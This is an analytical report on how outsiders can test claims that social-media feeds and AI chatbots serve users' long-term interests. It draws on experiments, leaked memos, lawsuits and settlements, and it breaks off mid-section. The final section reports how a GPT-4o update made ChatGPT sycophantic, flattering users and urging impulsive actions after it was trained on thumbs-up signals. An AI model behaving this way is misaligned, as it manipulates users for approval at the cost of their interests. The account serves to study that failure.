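Without the platform's help, the team had to contact over 250,000 people and spend more than $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison, but they made small effects harder to detect.

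The team's scoring models also needed checking. The team dropped one meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and never systematically validated the model that predicts what both parties would find valuable. If a platform used that prediction as its measure of user value, an auditor should ask for better evidence.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The simplest way to change a feed is with a setting the platform already provides. X lets people choose between an algorithmic "For You" feed and a "Following" feed, which was chronological in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of these feeds in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This method needs no extension to alter the feed and draws on X's full inventory. The final sample had 4,965 people, about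 85% of whom said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effect of turning the algorithm on for chronological users separately from the effect of turning it off for algorithmic users.

Turning the feed algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had no significant effect on political opinions, although that comparison included three times as many people. Neither change significantly affected polarisation, party loyalty or well-being.

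The likely explanation is that people changed which accounts they followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

A company that tests a ranking by removing it may miss the ranking's effects on existing users. Suppose a platform has used predicted survey answers for two years and then switches them off for a random group. Those users still have the habits they formed under the old ranking and follow the accounts they found through it, so the test might show no difference even if the survey predictions had done them a lot of good or harm. Randomly assigning new users, before the ranking has influenced whom they follow, would be a better test.

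Gauthier and colleagues' result on well-being is much weaker evidence than the one from Stray and colleagues. Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 SD. But like the platforms themselves, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm makes people use the service more.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

A company can remove most of these limits by taking part. It can change feeds in its phone app, draw on its whole inventory of posts and reach many more users. Meta took part in experiments with a group of academics during the 2020 US presidential election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 other researchers.

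In separate experiments, the team replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, reduced posts from like-minded sources, cut back reshared posts and removed political advertising. Stray and colleagues note that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or a range of other political attitudes. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of Facebook and Instagram.

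CJR, a US journalism magazine, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying these results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The researchers were more cautious, warning that a study of a few months can't assess the long-term impact of algorithms that people had already used for years, according to Fortune (2023). Gauthier and colleagues later supported that caution when they found that turning X's algorithm off didn't undo the effects of turning it on.

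Another problem, raised in a 2024 critique by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, is that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around election day, in the middle of the experiment, to limit misinformation. Comparing people with chronological and ranked feeds is still fair, because both groups were studied over the same weeks. But the ranking algorithm was unusually cautious for part of that time, so the comparison may be less informative about how Facebook ranks posts in an ordinary month. Readers could judge this if companies published a dated log of ranking changes with the results of every such experiment.

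The terms of the collaboration also attracted criticism. Meta said that neither its researchers nor the company could restrict or tamper with the findings. But its staff were closely involved in choosing the questions, methods and workflow. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

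Wagner's criticism concerns who chose the questions, not whether the answers were false. Letting the company influence that choice is a serious weakness when testing claims about long-term value, because a company can give academics complete freedom to publish and still never agree to the experiment that would test its claim. The 2020 studies examined politics, so their results neither support nor undermine a claim that Facebook ranks for what people value.

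### The plan to rank Facebook by repeated surveys

In March 2023, Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, announced an experiment that would come much closer. They had spent two years planning it with Meta employees and researchers from several universities. The article, which also appeared as WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, describes a study of Facebook users who agree to take part:

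1. For three months, the team repeatedly asks participants about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice.
2. It builds a model of how their answers depend on what was in their feeds, for example which sources and topics they saw.
3. It runs the experiment again, this time choosing posts that the model expects to produce the best answers over time.

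Meta's survey for Facebook Reels asks about a single video. Repeated surveys could reveal that a certain type of post pleases people at first but disappoints them over the following weeks. However, it would be difficult to work out which posts influenced each answer. People in the hostility experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, so one answer a week would cover about 1,100 posts. The model would need a great many participants to find a pattern, and Facebook is one of the few services that could supply them.

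Comparing the resulting feed with Facebook's ordinary one would come close to measuring V(L) − V(E), the difference in value between a feed built for a long-term objective and one built for engagement. The measurement wouldn't be exact, because Facebook's ordinary ranking already includes more than engagement. The researchers would also need an outcome that the model hadn't learned to predict, or they would repeat the weakness of Meta's Reels test. The objective would be the researchers' own, and Stray and Hadfield say explicitly that they aren't proposing their survey as the measure Meta should adopt, only showing that a platform could rank by answers collected over months.

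The contract deals with several of the objections to the 2020 studies. Outside researchers would write key parts of the code that Meta runs. Meta couldn't alter or delay the scientific paper except for legitimate privacy or confidentiality reasons. The results and any inventions would belong to the public. Researchers could talk openly about the collaboration and, if the project stopped, explain why. Meta would pay the University of Toronto to manage the academic side, but no outside researcher would receive money from the company.

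Even so, some organisations refused to join. They agreed that the questions were valuable but feared for their reputations, or had staff who saw any work with a big technology company as public relations. Their suspicion is understandable after the 2020 studies, but outsiders who refuse to work with the platform cannot run this experiment at all. Stray and Hadfield also doubt that a law could force a company to cooperate in good faith on something so complicated. Designing the core experiment took over a year, even with help from Meta's engineers.

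The experiment was due to start later in 2023. As of December 2026, no results or statement that the project ended appear to be public. The announcement is therefore evidence that such a test can be designed and that Meta was once willing to discuss it in detail, but it doesn't show which feed serves people better.

### Testing a platform's own objective

In the completed experiments, engagement ranking fairly consistently made people use a feed more, while the benefits they reported were small or undetectable. This is a good reason to doubt any company that cites rising use as proof of value. But users would not necessarily be happier with the alternatives researchers have built so far, since two of the five algorithms in the six-month experiment made people's reported experience worse.

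The findings may also go out of date. All the experiments on X took place before the platform introduced a new ranking system in 2026. Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago "might not be relevant to X today".

None of these studies tested an objective that a platform says it uses. They compared a platform's whole ranking with chronological order or with a ranking the researchers designed. Suppose a platform ranks by a mix of engagement and predicted survey answers, and its feed leaves people 0.05 SD more satisfied than a chronological one. The engagement part might produce the entire gain, or it might lower satisfaction by 0.02 SD while the survey part raises it by 0.07 SD. Turning off the whole algorithm would give the same result in both cases.

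An extension can't separate the two parts either, because it receives posts in their final order without the predictions that produced that order. Researchers could ask users the platform's survey question, train their own model on the answers and rerank the feed, but they would then be testing their own model on posts that the platform had already selected. If the new feed did badly, the company could fairly reply that its own predictions are better.

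A company could add a setting that lets users turn off the long-term objective in its ranking and changes nothing else. Researchers could then pay randomly chosen users to turn the objective off and others to leave it on, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds, and ask both groups months later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. The test would work on phones, use the platform's full inventory and require no private data from the company. Very large platforms in the EU already have to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, so they know how to run a second ranking alongside the main one.

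Outsiders would still need to trust that the setting works as labelled, though an auditor could check this in the code. They would also need more people than any of these teams has recruited. With two groups of about 2,500, as in the study of X's feeds, they would probably miss an effect smaller than 0.08 SD. Detecting 0.03 SD would take 17,400 people per group, which would cost roughly $1.5 million at the price Stray and colleagues paid to recruit each participant. That is a lot for a university but very little for any of the companies making the claim.

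## Leaked and court-disclosed internal research

A company's internal memos sometimes show why it chose one version of its feed over another, which outside experiments can't do. The memos become public when an employee leaks them or a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over. Either way, someone selects a few documents from a much larger set, and readers rarely know what the rest contain.

### Who chooses what becomes public

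The best-known leak came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network before leaving the company in 2021. She gave these "Facebook papers" to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator, and other news organisations later obtained redacted copies. Haugen could copy only what she could find, and she was looking for evidence of harm. Her lawyers chose which documents to attach to eight disclosures to the regulator, and journalists chose which passages to quote. Anyone can now check many of those quotations in a searchable archive called FBarchive, but it doesn't include studies that Haugen never copied.

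Court discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other its relevant documents, has more steps:

1. The people suing ask for documents on certain subjects. The company searches its files and hands over what it finds, except for confidential exchanges with its lawyers.
2. A court order usually stops the other side from publishing this material.
3. The plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most useful passages in their filings, often with the quotations blacked out in the public version.
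4. A judge decides what to unseal. Documents that either side shows to a jury generally become public too.

Plaintiffs can see much more than a whistleblower can, and they can question a memo's author under oath. The company can also present documents in its favour at trial, but until then the public mostly reads passages that one side chose to help win its case.

The exception for lawyers gives the company some control over the first step. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about teenagers, and ruled that the company couldn't keep those exchanges secret. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge in the states' case against Meta also raised concerns about the company's handling of legal privilege.

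### The points behind "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would favour posts people discuss with friends, it didn't reveal how much weight each kind of interaction carried. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the weights in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021, using the Haugen documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30, whether it was congratulatory or insulting. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

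Facebook presented the change as good for people's well-being. According to the internal memos, the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other forms of engagement during 2017. The two aims are compatible, but a company with both has a reason to keep the new ranking even if only engagement improves, and the leaked tests showed almost no benefit to users.

Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company's researchers that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their tone, but the estimate describes how publishers adapt to a ranking, which an ordinary A/B test would miss.

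A note about a meeting is the most useful document for judging what Facebook optimised. One part of the ranking boosted posts likely to set off long chains of reshares and comments. Staff had already removed this boost for posts about politics and health, and in April 2020 they proposed removing it more widely. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote after the meeting that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was Facebook's engagement score, so Zuckerberg was in effect willing to reject a change meant to reduce harm if it materially lowered engagement.

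Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any ranking and that it has a team to deal with this. It also said that political division in the US had been growing for decades before the change. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts Stepanov's account of how the company made the decision.

Facebook's experience with the angry emoji shows that improving the content users see may not always make them less active. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, citing internal documents, reported in The Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero in September 2020, and its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and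 less disturbing content but were just as active as before.

### Project Daisy

In 2019 and 2020, Facebook and Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, while still showing users the count on their own. The project, called Daisy, was meant to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they got. According to internal documents, it was also meant to show that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

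The Instagram test was the more extensive one, while the Facebook test covered only Australia. The documents give these effects on advertising, with margins of error:

| Outcome | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% ± 0.30 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
| Share of feed ads clicked | −0.61% ± 0.32 | −0.20% ± 0.27 |

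Instagram lost about 1% of revenue, though the true loss could have been between 0.1% and 1.9%. On Facebook, the estimate ranged from a 2.5% fall in revenue to a 2% rise. Engagement on Instagram also fell, both overall and among teenagers.

On both services, teenagers reported positive effects on themselves and others. Older Facebook users had hardly worried about likes. Some people missed the counts because they had used them to decide which posts were worth reading. One participant said he might only read a meme if it had, say, a hundred thousand likes.

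The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram and dropping it on Facebook, where teenagers made up only about 5% of users. It admitted that the findings didn't strongly support a launch and called the decision "a judgment call". One reason it gave for going ahead was the enthusiastic response from policymakers, journalists and academics. The team planned to launch on 3 March 2020, but a later document lists blocking the launch as an option because Daisy had failed to meet commercial metrics, including revenue targets.

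Instagram launched the feature in May 2021, switched off by default. The company said it was giving everyone a choice because hiding likes had helped some people and annoyed others. This is a reasonable argument given the mixed results, but few people change their settings, and Instagram could have hidden the counts by default for teenagers while still giving adults the choice. The documents show that the feature, which had some benefit for teenagers and a cost of about 1% of revenue, had to pass a commercial test, though they don't prove that revenue decided the matter. It reached users 14 months late and in a much weaker form.

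### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how deactivating Facebook affects people. According to internal documents cited in a lawsuit and quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression ...".

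US school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat described the study in a November 2025 filing. They allege that Meta stopped further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's handling of its cigarette research.

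The districts also say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If Meta had a valid experiment on Facebook's effects, that answer was at best incomplete. It could still have been literally true, for instance if Mercury included few teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He later explained that people who believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better once they stopped using it. This is a real weakness, because participants know they have quit Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. A test of two rankings has much less of this problem, because users usually can't tell which one they have.

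The public can't yet judge how serious the flaw was. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, the documents behind the filing were not public in November 2025, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Published accounts give neither effect sizes nor the number of participants. If the study had 300 people in each group, it could reliably have detected only effects of 0.23 SD or more, so a statistically significant result would probably have exaggerated the true effect. A study of 20,000 people would have been far more informative.

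More directly on ranking, the districts also allege in the filing that Meta recognised that optimising for teenagers' engagement meant showing them more harmful content, and did it anyway. Stone called the districts' case "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Readers would need the full document to settle this, including how Meta defined harmful content and how much more of it teenagers saw.

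### What other experiments found when people quit

Outside researchers Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow had already run a similar experiment, which they published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited Facebook users shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to stay off the site for four weeks. About 1,660 people who would accept less than $102 entered the experiment. The researchers paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the rest carried on as usual.

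Quitting Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family or watching television alone. An overall index of their well-being rose by 0.09 SD. They knew less about the news, but their views on political issues were less polarised. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook about 22% less than the control group, so some evidently preferred using it less.

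Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later analysed a much larger experiment, run with Meta as part of the 2020 election studies, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some users deactivated their account for the six weeks before the election, while the control group did so for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD more among those who stayed off Facebook for all six weeks than in the control group, and by 0.041 SD more for Instagram. Because the control group also deactivated for a week, these figures mostly measure the benefit of staying off for longer.

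Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments on social media use and mental health found an average effect that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics such as Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch reply that the review mixed very short breaks from social media with longer ones. They argue that a break of a few days may mostly measure the effects of withdrawal, and that the benefits appear only after a week or more.

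Mercury's reported result is therefore in the same direction as those of the two large deactivation experiments, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. Meta's objection also applies to those experiments, since their participants also knew they had quit. But Meta agreed to a deactivation experiment with outside academics in the same year as Mercury, so it can't have considered the method worthless. The likely improvements, of 0.04 to 0.09 SD, are small for an average user, though they could hide much larger effects on a minority, and they are much smaller than the word "causal" in a headline suggests.

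### Quitting removes much more than the ranking

Even a perfect version of Mercury wouldn't show whether Facebook ranks for long-term value. Someone who deactivates an account loses the feed along with messages, event invitations, notifications, advertisements and like counts. If they then feel better, losing any of these might be the reason.

The last two columns below compare a feed ranked for engagement with one ranked for a long-term objective. The figures are hypothetical average well-being scores on a scale of 0 to 10.

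| | Off the service | Engagement feed | Long-term feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Service 2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

A deactivation study of people who use the engagement feed finds that quitting either service gains them 0.2 points. But changing the ranking would help users of the first service by 0.6 points and harm users of the second by 0.2. The study can't reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how users fare under the changed ranking.

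Well-being may also differ from what people want on reflection. In the study by Allcott and three co-authors, the typical user asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, yet those who gave it up felt slightly better. People may misjudge what Facebook does for them, or they may value things that don't make them happier, such as news or contact with relatives. The amount people wanted for staying off longer fell by up to 14% after the experiment, so quitting changed some minds. But most still put a high price on the service after living without it, which is hard to explain if they had only been mistaken about its value.

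### TikTok's documents

TikTok's internal research became public largely by accident. In October 2024, more than a dozen US attorneys general sued the company over harm to young users. Kentucky blacked out the quotations from internal documents in its complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio found that anyone could read the hidden text by pasting it into another file. The station and NPR reported on the contents before a judge sealed the complaint.

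Kentucky's investigators drew the most attention with their claim that a user can become addicted to TikTok in under 35 minutes. TikTok had apparently worked out that people form a habit after watching 260 videos, and the investigators noted that a video can be as short as eight seconds, which gives a total of just under 35 minutes. With 30-second videos, the total would be over two hours. The investigators also chose the word "addicted", although TikTok's document was about forming a habit. Kentucky also quoted TikTok research that linked compulsive use to anxiety and to worse memory and analytical skills, but this was a correlation, so it can't show whether compulsive use caused these problems or resulted from them.

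The documents about TikTok's screen-time tool are much better evidence. The tool prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In TikTok's tests, it reduced their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107, about 1.4%. The company launched it anyway, and the complaint says TikTok judged the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee described the goal as contributing to daily active users and retention.

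A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also pointed to safety features the company had introduced voluntarily, including default screen-time limits. That part of the reply is weak because, in TikTok's own test, the limit had barely changed how much time teenagers spent on the app.

### How five bad studies can come from harmless features

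Both companies' complaint about cherry-picking deserves a proper answer, because selective disclosure can make an innocent company look guilty. Suppose a company studies 100 harmless features, testing each for harm at the 5% significance level. About five of the studies will find harm by chance. If an employee leaks only those five, readers see five separate experiments, all with significant evidence of harm. If the five studies had been picked at random, the chance that all of them would show harm would be about one in three million. A reader who takes the leak for a random sample will therefore be almost certain that the features are harmful.

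Now suppose that 20 of the 100 features really are harmful, and that each study has an 80% chance of detecting real harm:

| | No harmful features | 20 harmful features |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detect real harm | 0 | 16 |
| False alarms | 5 | 4 |
| **All studies that show harm** | **5** | **20** |
| Harmful results in a leak of five | 5 | 5 |

The leak looks the same whether all five results are false, as in the first case, or about four of the five are true, as in the second. Readers can tell the cases apart only if they know how many studies the company ran and how many showed harm.

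The Facebook papers attached to Haugen's disclosures include 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, but nobody outside Meta knows how many such studies the company had done. Court discovery is better in this respect because plaintiffs can ask for every study on a subject. A judge could also order the company to publish a list with the date, sample size and main result of each study. Such a list would reveal no individual's data and few trade secrets.

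The dispute over Instagram and body image is an example of selective quotation. According to the most quoted slide in the Facebook papers, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, but this figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that the survey covered 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that on the other 11, girls who struggled with a problem more often said Instagram helped than made things worse. It added that some of its research relied on only 40 teenagers.

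The reply corrects the impression that Instagram's own research found it harmful in every respect, but it doesn't remove the finding. A company that learns that many vulnerable girls blame its product for one serious problem has good reason to investigate, even if they credit it with helping with 11 others. Because the survey recorded the girls' own opinions about the cause, it can't establish that Instagram harmed the one group or helped the other.

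### What selection can't explain away

Unlike an experiment's result, a decision can't be due to chance. Stepanov's note about the meeting with Zuckerberg records what the chief executive required before a launch, and it would be just as informative if Haugen had left 10,000 other documents behind. The same is true of the goals that TikTok's staff set for the screen-time tool and the option of blocking Daisy because it had missed its revenue targets. No outside experiment or published ranking formula could have revealed any of these.

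The selection of documents still limits how far readers can generalise from them. If a company made 300 launch decisions and put engagement first in three of them, a leak of only those three would misrepresent it. Stepanov's note is stronger evidence than a typical example because it states a condition for a whole type of change rather than the outcome of one vote. Daisy is weaker evidence because a company might delay a single feature for many reasons.

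A single document can also disprove a sweeping statement. If a company says it never considers revenue when deciding on safety features, one memo showing that it did is enough. Most claims about long-term value are too vague to disprove this way. "We rank for what people find meaningful" is compatible with almost any memo, whereas "we don't launch changes that lower satisfaction" would be easy to disprove.

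Old documents also provide little evidence about current ranking. Facebook has changed its formula many times since 2020, and its January 2026 statement about survey predictions for Reels concerns a system that didn't exist when Haugen left. Leaks can show that a company once described its goals more favourably in public than in private, but not that it is doing so now. They are, however, a good reason to ask for the equivalent records from this year.

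### The Los Angeles verdict

Juries began to rule on this kind of evidence in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million was compensation and half was punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

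The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The case also concerned the companies' failure to warn users of the risks (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

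Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social media site (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. The New Mexico case has little to do with what a feed is optimised for.

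The Los Angeles verdict is important for the companies' legal duties, but it establishes less about their feeds than the headlines might imply. The jury decided what had happened to one person, Kaley, and because the case was civil, it only had to find this more likely than not. It didn't have to decide whether the average user is worse off, or whether another ranking would have served Kaley better. The verdict awarded damages but didn't require either company to measure anything or publish its research.

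### Meta's settlement with the states

The next trial, which might have put many more documents on the public record, began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of harming children and misleading the public about the risks. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the trial was due to last through October but ended after less than ten days, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg never testified (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

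The settlement therefore established no facts about Meta's products, though some of the officials who signed it wrote as if it had. The attorney general of Washington, DC, said Meta's own research had "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. Mercury, at least, can't support the claim of addiction, because a week without Facebook may show how people feel when they stop using it but not whether they had been unable to stop.

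The settlement requires large changes for users under 18. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and the option of a feed without personalisation. The settlement also bans Meta from showing like counts to minors, so hiding them, which Instagram made optional in 2021, will become compulsory for teenagers. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) justifies the ban by saying that research has linked visible like counts to poor mental health. Meta's Daisy research supports the ban less strongly than that suggests, since the company's researchers found some benefits for teenagers but thought the evidence for a launch was far from decisive.

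Several of the terms could produce new evidence. An independent auditor with "expansive access to information" will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. According to Minnesota, the auditor and the states will assess whether the new features work as well as whether Meta has introduced them. This assessment is the closest the terms come to requiring measurement, but it covers the safety features and not the ranking of the feed. Meta also has to apply the main features to all minors by default, and without a random control group, the auditor will struggle to separate the features' effects from those of other changes.

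The option of a non-personalised feed is more promising for research. With their parents' consent, teenagers could join an experiment that randomly assigns them to a personalised or a non-personalised feed, as Gauthier and colleagues did with adults on X. The experiment would test personalisation as a whole, but not the objective it optimises.

Meta also says the settlement will establish an independent foundation for social media research, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CyberInsider adds that the foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it for research into teenagers' well-being. This could give outsiders logs and survey answers from the same people. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the foundation would still need Meta's help to change anyone's feed.

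A court can now punish Meta for misleading statements about its safety features. That may lead the company to describe its time limits more carefully, but the ban probably doesn't cover a claim that Reels ranks for people's "true interests" unless Meta presents the ranking as a safety feature.

In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Emory law professor Matthew Lawrence said that the agreement has "no real disclosure of harm" and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data. He had had only an hour with the text, and he may be partly wrong about monitoring, because the auditor has access to information. He seems right about disclosure, because the auditor reports to the states and not to the public.

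Commentators have compared the deal to the tobacco settlement of 1998. That agreement required cigarette companies to post millions of pages of documents from the lawsuits on public websites, and researchers still use them. California's summary lists no similar duty for Meta. Such a duty would have let outsiders look up how many people took part in Mercury and how large the effects were.

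## Checking AI developers' claims about what their models optimise

Companies that build AI chatbots have begun to make the same kind of claim as the platforms. OpenAI says it doesn't tune ChatGPT to hold people's attention, and Anthropic says it wants its chatbot, Claude, to serve people's long-term interests. In some ways a chatbot is easier to check than a feed because anyone can ask it questions, but the companies' claims cover more than how it answers.

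### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, since the chatbot can now book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This measure, retention, has the same weaknesses here as it does for a feed. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the measure or give any figures.

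The most recent version is shorter and firmer. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote under the heading "Long-term value", "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also said that it puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI published the post to announce advertising in the free version of ChatGPT and the cheapest paid one.

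Advertising weakens an argument OpenAI made in August 2025, that its goals matched its users' goals because people who got real help would keep subscribing. Subscribers who don't see ads pay the same fee however much they use the product, so extra hours add to OpenAI's computing costs without adding revenue. When users do see ads, OpenAI can show them more the longer they stay.

Anthropic's statement, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, is much longer and concerns how the chatbot should behave. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says that Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, avoid flattery, and be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. Claude also shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse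 on reflection", which is close to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's definition of long-term user value. Anthropic adds in its announcement that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

The constitution sets out what Anthropic intends, but not how the company would measure success. For example, Askell and Carlsmith want people to feel better off after talking to Claude. A survey could test this, but they don't mention one. They admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. They promise to be open about the gaps, for instance in system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models, but this leaves Anthropic to decide which gaps to disclose.

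### OpenAI's claim in five parts

OpenAI's claim contains the same five propositions as a platform's, the first of which is that the measure exists. Return visits are easy to count, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it knows whether people did what they came for. A user may end a conversation after one answer because it settled the matter or because they gave up. OpenAI could ask users, or use another model to classify the conversations, but it would need to check how accurate the replies or classifications were.

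It is also unclear which decisions OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent" covers. It could be true of how OpenAI trains a model and false of how it decides which model to launch. OpenAI has said that it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new model on users, without saying whether these include time. Still, the statement is more definite than most platform claims. Hardly any document could disprove a claim that OpenAI cares about usefulness, but a single internal target for minutes per user would disprove this one.

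Whether people did what they came for is a good measure of value for tasks with a clear end, such as repairing a spreadsheet. It works less well when people come for something they wouldn't want on reflection. A student who wants a finished essay and gets one counts as a success, but may have learned nothing. Someone who asks for reassurance every night and always gets it also counts as a success, both on this measure and on return visits.

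To show that the measure has lasting benefits for users, OpenAI would have to compare a version of ChatGPT developed with the measure to one developed without it. It would have to follow the users of both versions for months and report results separately for heavy users and minors. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its statements.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, a few months before the first of these statements, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The episode is useful because OpenAI later described what it had rewarded and why it had launched the update.

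Late in its training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to many prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals and their weights do much the same job as the weights in a feed's ranking formula. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this is what happened:

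1. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
2. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them.
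3. OpenAI went with the positive results and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
4. ChatGPT began to flatter its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.
5. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

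OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The hypothetical scores below show how adding another signal can weaken the main one.

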